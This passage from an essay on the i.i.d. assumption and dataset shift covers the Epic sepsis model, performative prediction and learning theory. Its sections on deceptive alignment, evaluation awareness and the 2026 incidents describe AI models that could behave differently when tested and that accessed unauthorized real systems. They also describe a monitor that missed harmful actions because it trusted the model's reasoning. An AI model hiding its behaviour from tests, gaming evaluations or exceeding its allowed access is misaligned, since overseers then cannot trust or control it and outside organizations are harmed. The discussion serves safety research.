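The sketches were less clearly out of distribution for CLIP. They differ from ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP's 400 million training pictures came from the internet and probably include many sketches. Dataset shift is a difference between training and deployment data, so the same test can be a large shift for one model and a small one for another. If a developer does not disclose the training data, outsiders cannot compare it with the test data, whether to estimate importance weights or to train a classifier that tells the two apart. They also cannot confirm that the training data excluded a public test set. If it included the test set, the score partly measures memorization.

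Even with full disclosure, the older theory would offer little. Suppose a kind of image makes up 0.001 percent of a collection of 400 million and 30 percent of the cases in deployment. Its importance weight is 30,000, so multiplying the training-distribution error by the largest weight gives no useful bound on the deployment error. Yet the collection contains 4,000 such images, which may be plenty to learn from. The bound depends on the images' share of the training data, but what a model can learn about them depends more on their number and difficulty.

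This may explain why very large models often handle unusual inputs well without any guarantee that they will. It also makes it more important to test models on cases from their intended use, because a user can no longer tell from a description of the training set which cases are new.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an often fatal reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually evaluate such models by the AUROC, the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

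In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

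Part of the gap came from a difference in the definition of sepsis, not from a change in the patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a team member who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical use. A test on new patients with Epic's own labels would have missed this difference.

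The patients changed abruptly in 2020. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts that April, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests dataset shift as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed hospital. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been justified.

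*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside estimates of the AUROC ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between the estimates was due to chance.

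In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version prospectively on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. To compare the health systems, the study set the alert threshold at each one so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

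| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the new one did better on the same patients at every site. This time the outside results were also close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

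The AUROC is also a poor guide to how much work the alerts create. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, and the model wrongly flagged only 4 percent of its patients without sepsis. Yet four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis, because the condition was so rare there. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half the flagged patients would have had it. The model updates its scores every 15 minutes, and staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 individual high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours.

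The study also left out between 10 and 30 percent of the sepsis cases at each site. These patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage. A hospital that applied the published figures to all its patients would overestimate how many cases the alerts could detect.

In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organizations still used the first. Wong and colleagues advised hospitals to check the model on their own patients. This is easier for a hospital than it was for Hand's bank, which had to wait two years. At the four health systems, half of the sepsis cases met the clinical definition within nine hours of the patient's arrival.

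## Systems that change their own data or can tell a test from real use (from 2016)

When a hospital checks a sepsis model on its own patients, alerts that work can look like errors. Suppose a nurse responds to an alert, doctors treat the patient early, and sepsis never develops. The records then show a false alarm. Using the model has changed the data, although the patients are the same as before. A model retrained on those records would rate such patients as low-risk and might stop flagging them.

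The test and deployment distributions can also differ if a model can tell whether people are testing it. Its behaviour in tests may then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, even if the tasks are identical.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. In its main example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts likewise change which roads drivers take. In both cases the data respond to what the learner does, even though there is no opponent trying to defeat it, as there is in Littlestone's theory.

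Perdomo and colleagues replaced the single fixed distribution with a map. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using that model. They then defined two kinds of good model:

- A model is optimal if its average loss on the cases it gives rise to is as low as any model can achieve on the cases that model would give rise to.
- A model is stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the cases that this one gives rise to.

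Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data that its own use generates.

Suppose the average outcome is 10 plus half the published forecast, and a forecaster always publishes the average of the latest outcomes. The table compares this case with one where the average outcome is 10 plus 1.2 times the forecast.

| Round | Forecast when the factor is 0.5 | Forecast when the factor is 1.2 |
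|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |

With a factor of 0.5, the forecast approaches 20, and each round of retraining halves the remaining distance. With a factor of 1.2, a stable forecast exists at −50, but each round increases the forecast's distance from it by 20 percent.

The general condition involves three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. (The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.) The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

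ε < γ/β.

Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a simple forecast, β equals γ, so ε must be less than 1 to guarantee that the distance shrinks, which holds for a factor of 0.5 but not 1.2.

If a small change in the forecast can have a large effect, there may be no stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives it at least a 50 percent chance of a jam, and otherwise all take it. If the app forecasts a jam, the road stays empty, so the retrained model forecasts an empty road, which all the drivers then take and jam. Retraining keeps alternating between the two forecasts forever.

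In the forecasting example, 20 is both stable and optimal. Perdomo and colleagues used a biased coin to show that the two can differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and that each further point on the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because it makes the true chance 75 percent. But a forecast of 83.3 percent has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the true chance is then only 76.7 percent. The higher forecast is inaccurate, but it lowers the error overall by making the coin more predictable. A bank could likewise reduce its error by pushing customers who might not repay into default, so the model with the lowest error is not necessarily the one people should want.

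This theory drops the premise of one distribution but requires the map D to stay fixed, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. The theory therefore covers only changes that the model causes. When Perdomo and colleagues extended their results to finite samples, they also assumed that the cases collected in each round are independent draws from that round's distribution.

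The evidence comes mostly from proofs and simulations. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but used a formula to simulate how applicants would change them in response to the model. A 2023 survey also titled *Performative Prediction* describes a proof that retraining also converges for generative models trained partly on their own output, if that output is a small enough part of the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends these stability results to language models, and cites other work in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lost parts of the original distribution.

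A forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in holding that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. Measuring ε in a real market or hospital would require deploying different models and comparing the results, which is expensive and sometimes unethical.

### A model that behaves well until deployment

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, listed robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems. The paper dealt with accidents, such as those a cleaning robot might cause if behavior it learned in one kind of building were dangerous in another.

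*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) described how training might produce a model that pursues its own goal and behaves as its developers want only to avoid being modified. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. The harm would become visible only when the model stopped cooperating, either at random or after a change in its inputs.

A small shift that has little to do with the task is usually harmless, but a deceptive model could use any detectable difference between training and deployment as a signal to change its behaviour. If the signal never occurs in training, its importance weight is infinite, and the error under the training distribution does not bound the error in deployment.

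The paper gave reasons to doubt that developers could remove every detectable difference between training and deployment. One was that people often want machine learning systems to solve new problems. Another was that training changes a model's parameters, so a model that could detect those changes would always detect when they stopped. The paper added that a model might have an incentive to deceive even if it could not tell training from deployment.

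In 2020, AI safety researchers debated how much protection the i.i.d. assumption offers against such a model. The argument that it does protect is that if the validation cases, which developers hold out to check a model before release, come from the same distribution as the deployment cases, the rate of harmful behaviour in validation is a good estimate of the rate in deployment. Developers would see that the model was harmful and not release it. This safeguard depends on validation matching deployment, whatever the training data, although training data that matches the validation cases helps the model perform well.

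The critic replied that validation and deployment never present identical conditions to a model that can tell them apart, because developers run the validation cases before release and the deployment cases after it. Suppose a model forecasts an epidemic sensibly until it learns that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and then gives a forecast designed to cause panic. Developers could assign cases to validation and deployment at random and still see nothing wrong in testing, because nobody would have factored the number yet.

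The critic also argued that any set of examples could have come from infinitely many distributions, so even ordinary success on new cases depends on which patterns the learning method favours. The defender thought this had little bearing on safety, because if a method favoured the wrong patterns, its model would do badly in validation and never reach users. That answer is convincing for an ordinary bad model, but not for one that behaves differently in validation than in use.

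### What random checks would secure

The critic proposed that developers keep checking randomly chosen answers after release. The defender objected that this still relied on the i.i.d. argument, because randomly dividing the deployment cases gives the checked and unchecked samples the same distribution. The critic largely agreed, but also wanted to let people approve an answer if the model could justify it convincingly, without independently finding the true answer. The defender doubted that a convincing justification shows that an answer is right.

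The defender seems right about the mathematics. But random checks during deployment need a weaker assumption than tests before release, because the checkers themselves choose the cases at random. Suppose they check n cases from one month and find no failures. If the model had failed on a share p of that month's cases, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − p)^n, which is below 5 percent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. If they find no failures in 3,000 cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the month's failure rate was below 0.1 percent. This holds even if the month's cases depend on each other, drift or differ completely from the training data.

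The two remaining conditions are that the model cannot predict which answers people will check and that the checkers recognize any failure they see.

The result is an average and covers only the month in question. If developers check a random 1 percent of cases, they have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one misbehavior when a model misbehaves 300 times, but only a 1 percent chance when it misbehaves once. Random checks are much better at limiting frequent small harms than at preventing a single disaster. The critic acknowledged that the proposal gave only average-case guarantees.

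### Measurements of evaluation awareness

By 2025, researchers were measuring how well language models recognize tests, an ability they call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction served a practical need. The models' AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

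Which model wrote a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in these scores, and every model that judged the transcripts rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. The questions may also prompt a suspicion that the model would not otherwise have had, and a model could answer them dishonestly.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had access to OpenAI's traffic and found a much sharper separation. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify its conversations, and separately searched its written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test.

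| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| A mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% |

The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users informally testing it or asking for help with school assignments.

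There is evidence that some models act on the knowledge that they are being tested, though recognizing a test when asked does not prove that a model does so. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with this awareness.

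Evaluators have had to discard results for this reason. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of another model for the same reason. Such remarks can also become more common as training continues. In one training run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the rate rose from 2 percent early in training to 20.6 percent late in training.

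### Testing on real conversations

One remedy is to make validation cases out of deployment cases. Williams and colleagues took real conversations from users who had allowed this, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. When they tried this with GPT-5.2, it classified 5.1 percent of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real use.

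They then used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2.

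The largest errors came mainly from differences between the software in the simulation and the software in deployment, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the software had matched exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

The software is harder to reproduce when a model works as a programmer and issues hundreds of commands. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the responses to those commands. A third model, based on GPT-5.4, then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent once the simulator had access to the original session, the code and other records. Guessing would give 50 percent. The simulator therefore came close to removing the differences that the 2019 paper discussed, as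 far as a detector like GPT-5.4 can tell, though a more capable model might still notice some.

Sampling can also miss rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it does is about 10 percent. And old conversations contain no examples of uses that a new model makes possible.

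### When the simulation was real

The usual worry is that a model will behave better in a test than in deployment. In 2026, several Claude models did harm in real systems during what they had been told was a test. Anthropic analysed the cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In four incidents, models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Like the moon's echo at Thule, the open connection was missing from the designers' picture of the environment. (In a separate incident, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the UK AI Security Institute had given a model internet access on purpose.)

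Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, when it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September. It now considers the reasoning of some of the models biased, and regrets making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1 percent of its steps.

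Anthropic also replayed a moment just before the model committed to a harmful plan. When Anthropic added realistic details, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22 percent of runs.

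Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model engaged with the target from about 69 to 23 percent.

Anthropic could not identify a single cause but suggests that training may have contributed. Many training environments are simulations, so models may lean towards assuming they are in one when they are uncertain. This would be prior probability shift. As an invented example, suppose 999 of every 1,000 training environments are simulated, and a model then sees evidence 100 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. Based on the training frequencies, the chance that the environment is simulated is still 91 percent. If half the environments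 in deployment are real, the correct figure is 1 percent. But such a shift would not explain why Mythos 5 so often continued after acknowledging that the target might be real.

The incident also bears on the 2020 disagreement about accepting a model's justifications. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. Random checks by such a monitor would have underestimated the failure rate, however well people had chosen the sample.

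Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and Anthropic has since rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It also recreated the situation in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model reasoned as if at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was correct. The figures therefore don't measure how often these models would do the same to systems they believed were real. More realistic simulations would provide better evidence, but if developers also trained models on them, the models might learn that even very realistic situations are usually simulated.

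## Whether the assumption does the job of an environment model

Smith's environment models describe a program's surroundings, for example that vehicles contain metal or that strong echoes come from missiles or meteors. The i.i.d. assumption is instead about the relation between a learner's training cases and the cases it is later applied to. Learning theorists have rarely compared the two, so what follows is an argument rather than an established view.

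### What the two premises share

Both guarantees have the form "E implies S", and neither proof contains a step that checks E. A proof that the Thule system met its specification would have been valid with or without a moon, and the theorem of Blumer and colleagues is valid whether or not the city opens a cycle lane. In both cases, a false E can lead to failure even though the mathematics is correct.

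In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni offered the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis as one reply to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. In a review of the book, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) pointed out that a learner could predict lung cancer quite accurately from nicotine stains on people's clothes. If a government then had everyone's clothes washed, the learner's rule would wrongly predict a fall in cancer. Vapnik's bound doesn't cover this case, because it applies to the distribution the data came from, and the policy changes that distribution.

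Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe a gap similar to the one Smith found between the model and the world, though they don't cite him. They separate two inferences. The machine infers from its training examples to other cases, and a test measures how well it does this. People then infer that the places where they deploy the machine will resemble the test. The measured accuracy carries over only if people are right about that, and the test provides no evidence that they are.

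### Where they differ

The i.i.d. assumption does not require designers to list what is in the environment, so they cannot omit the moon by mistake, and they can use it unchanged for spam, lions and loans. This is a real advantage over an environment model, but it makes the assumption harder to criticize usefully. If a model lists missiles, meteors and the atmosphere as the only sources of strong radar echoes, a reviewer may notice that the moon is missing. A reviewer told that all cases come independently from one distribution can reply only that this is probably not quite true, without knowing where it fails.

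People can also make the assumption true by design. A hospital with 100,000 patient records can pick 1,000 at random, have doctors label them, and estimate a rule's error on the rest. Random selection makes the sample relate to the records as the assumption requires, whatever illnesses the patients have. Engineers can sometimes do the same for an environment model, as when a fence around a factory robot ensures that nobody is within reach, but they cannot remove everything that might interfere, such as the moon. Random sampling is also limited, because the hospital can draw only from existing records, which don't include next year's patients.

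The assumption is also partly testable, for example with the gambler's bets against exchangeability. Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, wrote that the data sets used to compare learning methods generally fail such tests, so much so that researchers routinely shuffle the examples first. Shuffling makes the assumption true of the split between training and test examples. It also hides the evidence that the assumption was false of the original order, and a deployed system receives its cases unshuffled.

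Shafer called the i.i.d. assumption "a very special assumption" and asked how often it is reasonable. He argued that learned systems succeed partly because many methods need only a fairly stable relation between inputs and labels. Harman and Kulkarni replied in the same symposium, Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), that the assumption is reasonable for some tasks, such as reading handwritten postal codes, and that the basic theory works well enough if conditions change slowly enough.

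That reply depends on the fact that a rule's error can change only as much as the distribution does, whereas "E implies S" gives no support to S once E is false. A rule's error is the probability of the event that it gets a case wrong, so if no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, neither does the error. At the traffic lights, the largest change in any event's probability was the 18-point rise in bicycles, and the error rose by 18 points. A slightly false i.i.d. assumption is therefore almost as good as a true one for predicting the average error.

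The Thule system's average error may also have been very low, since most of what it tracked was not the moon. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that learned systems fail less severely than verified ones.

### Held-out cases and simulated ones

Smith objected that simulations omit whatever the model omits. His objection, as he stated it, does not apply to a held-out test set, because a recording can contain the moon's echo even if nobody thought of the moon. In this respect, testing a learned system is more like experience in use, which Smith trusted, than like simulation.

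The data still depend partly on people's choices about where and when to record, which variables to keep and how to assign labels. Epic, for example, used billing codes to label sepsis. The test set reflects all the same choices as the training set.

Some uses have no test cases at all. Spelda and Stritecky discuss astronomers who combine signals from widely separated radio telescopes to form pictures of very distant objects. The signals are too sparse and noisy to determine a single picture, so a learned method fills the gaps by favoring small patches like those in its training images, which are ordinary photographs or synthetic images. A test on held-out photographs shows that the method can reconstruct photographs, but nobody has a reference picture of the distant object, so astronomers have to assume that its patches resemble those in the training images. Climate scientists who reconstruct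 the distant past similarly assume that geological processes were the same then as now. Smith's complaint applies almost in full to these cases, since the test can contain only what people already have or can synthesize.

### Choosing variables can create or remove a shift

In *Projection and Projectability*, Corfield looked at these choices in the MNIST digits. Someone decided to photograph the digits, divide the photographs into pixels, centre them and scale them to one size, but not to record the time, the place or the pen. Each decision relied on an expectation about what matters.

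Whether there is a distribution shift depends on which inputs are used. In one of Corfield's examples, the top left pixel is dark in 80 percent of the training images and 20 percent of the test images, but is unrelated to the digit shown. If the pixel is an input, there is a covariate shift, and images with a dark pixel have an importance weight of 0.25 while the others have a weight of 4. Cropping the pixel out removes the shift.

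Adding input variables can create a distribution shift. If the inputs include the time of observation, every learning problem involves a shift, because no training example comes from the future. The training and deployment inputs then don't overlap, and the importance weights are infinite. Engineers avoid this by leaving the date out, which amounts to judging that it doesn't matter.

A good choice of variables must do more than make the training and deployment distributions match. If a learner discards every variable, the training and deployment inputs become identical but useless for prediction. Corfield adds that the cases merged by dropping a variable should have similar labels, and beyond the training data, people can judge this only from background knowledge. He observes that people would be much less confident about ignoring a variable if the same numbers had meaningless names.

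Corfield connects this to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before some future date t, or blue and not observed before t. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support both the prediction that emeralds first seen after t will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

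The puzzle bears directly on the words "identically distributed", although Corfield does not put it in quite this way:

| What happens after t | In terms of green and blue | In terms of grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| New emeralds are green | All green before and after: no shift | All grue before, all bleen after: complete shift |
| New emeralds are blue | All green before, all blue after: complete shift | All grue before and after: no shift |

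The statement that the labels keep the same distribution is therefore compatible with either future. It predicts green emeralds only if the labels are "green" and "blue". We need a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need one to define "green", so the date alone doesn't make "grue" illegitimate. Institutions also use labels whose definitions include dates. If a bank counts three months of arrears as default until 2020 and four months afterwards, its word "default" works rather like "grue".

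Goodman's answer was that "green" is established in the language because people have used it to make successful predictions. Corfield thinks people also rely on what they know about the world. They know enough about minerals and light to see no way that the date on which someone first looks at a stone could affect its colour. They also know that leaves that were green from May to July will not be green in November.

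According to Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, Harman and Kulkarni's learning-theoretic reply is to treat the preference for "green" as a limit on the class of hypotheses or a bias within it. This describes the preference but doesn't explain why it is the right one.

Formal learning theory, a separate tradition that studies which methods eventually reach the truth, offers a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), revised in 2026, compares a method that predicts green until a blue emerald turns up with one that always predicts that the next emerald will be blue. If all emeralds are green, the second method never discovers it, whereas the first settles on the truth either way. This argument works in both vocabularies, but it gives no assurance about the next emerald. It also depends on which sequences of observations are considered possible, and according to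 the entry, the same reasoning favours "grue" for some other sets of possibilities.

### Populations instead of distributions

Besides a vocabulary, the i.i.d. assumption needs something for the distribution to describe. Höltgen and Williamson argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* (2024) that in most applications there is no true distribution to find. Suppose a lender's records, covering millions of people, include three with a certain very favourable profile, and two of the three defaulted. If the true distribution is the one in the records, the probability of default for this profile is two-thirds. One more such customer would change it to one-half or three-quarters, and counting 20 years of lending instead of ten might change it too. No sensible lender would want to learn such a number. Höltgen and Williamson accept that a fixed distribution can be a useful idealization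 for very stable devices such as roulette wheels, but their argument is mainly about predictions about people.

They show that learning theory can do without the distribution. Take l + k cases, all of them fixed in advance, and choose l for training without putting any back. Let the class of hypotheses have VC dimension h. If k ≥ l > 2/ε, then the share of possible choices for which some hypothesis's error on the other k cases differs from its training error by more than ε is less than

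9 · ((2l)^h / h!) · e^(−ε²l/4).

For the rules "at most a", with ε = 0.05, this share falls below 1 percent when l is about 28,400. The 1971 bound needed about 56,400 examples for a similar guarantee. The proof is a slight modification of Vapnik's. It counts the ways of choosing a training set and shows, without using probabilities, that few of them are misleading.

To apply the result, people must assume that their training set is not one of those few. That assumption is safe if the set was chosen at random, with every choice equally probable. But training sets usually consist of the earliest cases. Suppose the population consists of 1,000 cases at the traffic lights before the cycle lane opened and 1,000 after, with 20 bicycles in the first group and 200 in the second. About 19 in 20 random choices of 1,000 cases would include between 96 and 124 bicycles, but the earliest 1,000 include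 only 20. The theorem allows for such a choice as one of a tiny minority, but anyone who trains a model on past cases and deploys it on future ones makes that choice.

Höltgen and Williamson also use a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that describes this problem exactly. With N cases in the population and l in the sample, the difference between a rule's error in the two is, in size,

|ρ| · √((N − l)/l) · σ,

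where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and being a case the rule gets wrong. At the lights, the old rule is wrong on 2 percent of the sample and 11 percent of the population. The formula gives 0.29 × 1 × 0.31, which is indeed 9 points.

In large populations, even a weak correlation between being sampled and being misclassified matters. If the rule is wrong on 10 percent of a million cases and this correlation, ρ, is 0.01, the error rate in a sample of 10,000 will be off by about 3 percentage points. In a random sample of the same size, it would typically be off by 0.3 points.

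This formula suggests a better E than "the data are i.i.d.", namely that how cases got into the sample had almost nothing to do with whether the rule gets them wrong. A bank manager or a nurse could argue about whether that is true. But nobody can calculate ρ before deployment, because it depends on errors that have not happened yet.

The i.i.d. assumption does only part of an environment model's job. It serves as the unproved E in the argument, but it does not describe the surroundings. People supply that description when they choose the variables, the labels and the population, often without writing it down. Höltgen and Williamson complain that researchers usually take the input variables as given and hardly discuss them. Shafer gives a case where the choice cannot be hidden. At a trial, each of the opposing lawyers invites the juror to see the defendant as part of a quite different series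 of examples, and Shafer thinks machine learning offers no guidance on which to choose.

### Whether the theory can justify its own premise

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that no learning algorithm has any justification. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. Every method of prediction makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over all eight, every method is wrong half the time.

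The weak point is the average, which gives each history the same probability. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin every morning, in which case yesterday's oatmeal contains no information about today's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They still accept from the theorems that no method can learn from data alone. They argue that standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a class of hypotheses, and should be required to do as well as possible relative to whatever class the user supplies. By that standard, picking the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes is better than picking the one with the most. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that there is a justification relative to a class, but no absolute justification for any class.

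This resembles Smith's relative consistency, with the class of hypotheses in place of the model of the world. The resemblance is only partial, because in the classical theorems "as well as possible" refers to the error on cases from the distribution that supplied the examples. A user can change the class of hypotheses but not the assumption that future cases come from that distribution.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that learning theory cannot show that future cases will resemble past ones, because its guarantees already assume this and the argument would be circular. They propose aiming for optimality instead of reliability. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they would weight competing methods by their past success and follow the weighted average. After n predictions with m methods, the average's success rate is at most 1.78·√(ln m / n) below that of the best method. For ten methods,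 this bound is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.85 after 100,000.

Like other regret bounds, this one holds for any sequence of events. But it is useful only if at least one method is good and the learner receives the correct answers, and the astronomers never receive them.

A stronger objection is that the PAC framework is circular. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (Kim and Kang, 2024) distinguishes needing the i.i.d. assumption from satisfying it, and argues that a machine could ensure the assumption is satisfied only by first learning that the distribution stays the same. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (Kim and Kang, 2026) develops this argument into a theorem about tasks whose target is the true probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow.

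The argument begins with PAC learning, which measures how often the machine is wrong. Here the machine is wrong on any day when its forecast differs from that day's true probability. We can't tell from the weather whether it was wrong, since rain can follow whether the probability was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The i.i.d. assumption fills this gap by making the true probability the same every day. But this is a claim about what the machine was supposed to learn. Kim and Kang grant that the derivation is valid but deny that it amounts to learning. They add that it does not use the data, because the guarantee holds whatever the data are.

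Most of this charge fails. "If A, then B" is not circular unless A already contains B, and the assumption that a probability is constant leaves its value open. Suppose a coin has the same chance of heads on every toss, and 700 of 1,000 tosses land heads. The estimate is 70 percent, give or take about 3 points. Under the same assumption, 200 heads would have given 20 percent, so the data determine the estimate. The proof also states that the machine can compute the error of anything learnable "by definition", but the definition of PAC learning requires only that the error probably be low. The theorem bounds the lion learner's error even though the learner never calculates it.

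Kim and Kang are right, as Spelda and Stritecky were, that people who use the theorem have to assert A as well as "if A, then B", and that no finite record implies A. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone offers the theorem, or its past successes, as the reason to believe A. Verifiers are in the same position, since proving "E implies S" is not circular, but the proof cannot support E.

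Kim and Kang's alternative shows how much a theory gives up by avoiding the premise. They require the machine to derive the truth of what it has learned from recorded data and mathematics alone. Their example of success is a corpus of every sentence people have used up to a certain date. A machine with the whole corpus can count how often any sentence occurs. In Höltgen and Williamson's terms, the sample is then the entire population, and there are no other cases to predict. Kim and Kang leave sentences nobody has used yet as an open problem.

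### Putting a model of the world beside the learned parts

Some researchers want to specify the environment explicitly again. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2016, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry named environment modelling as one of the main obstacles to verifying systems with learned parts. Someone who verifies a circuit usually knows which signals can reach it, but the designers of a self-driving car may not know which other road users there will be, or even which variables describe them.

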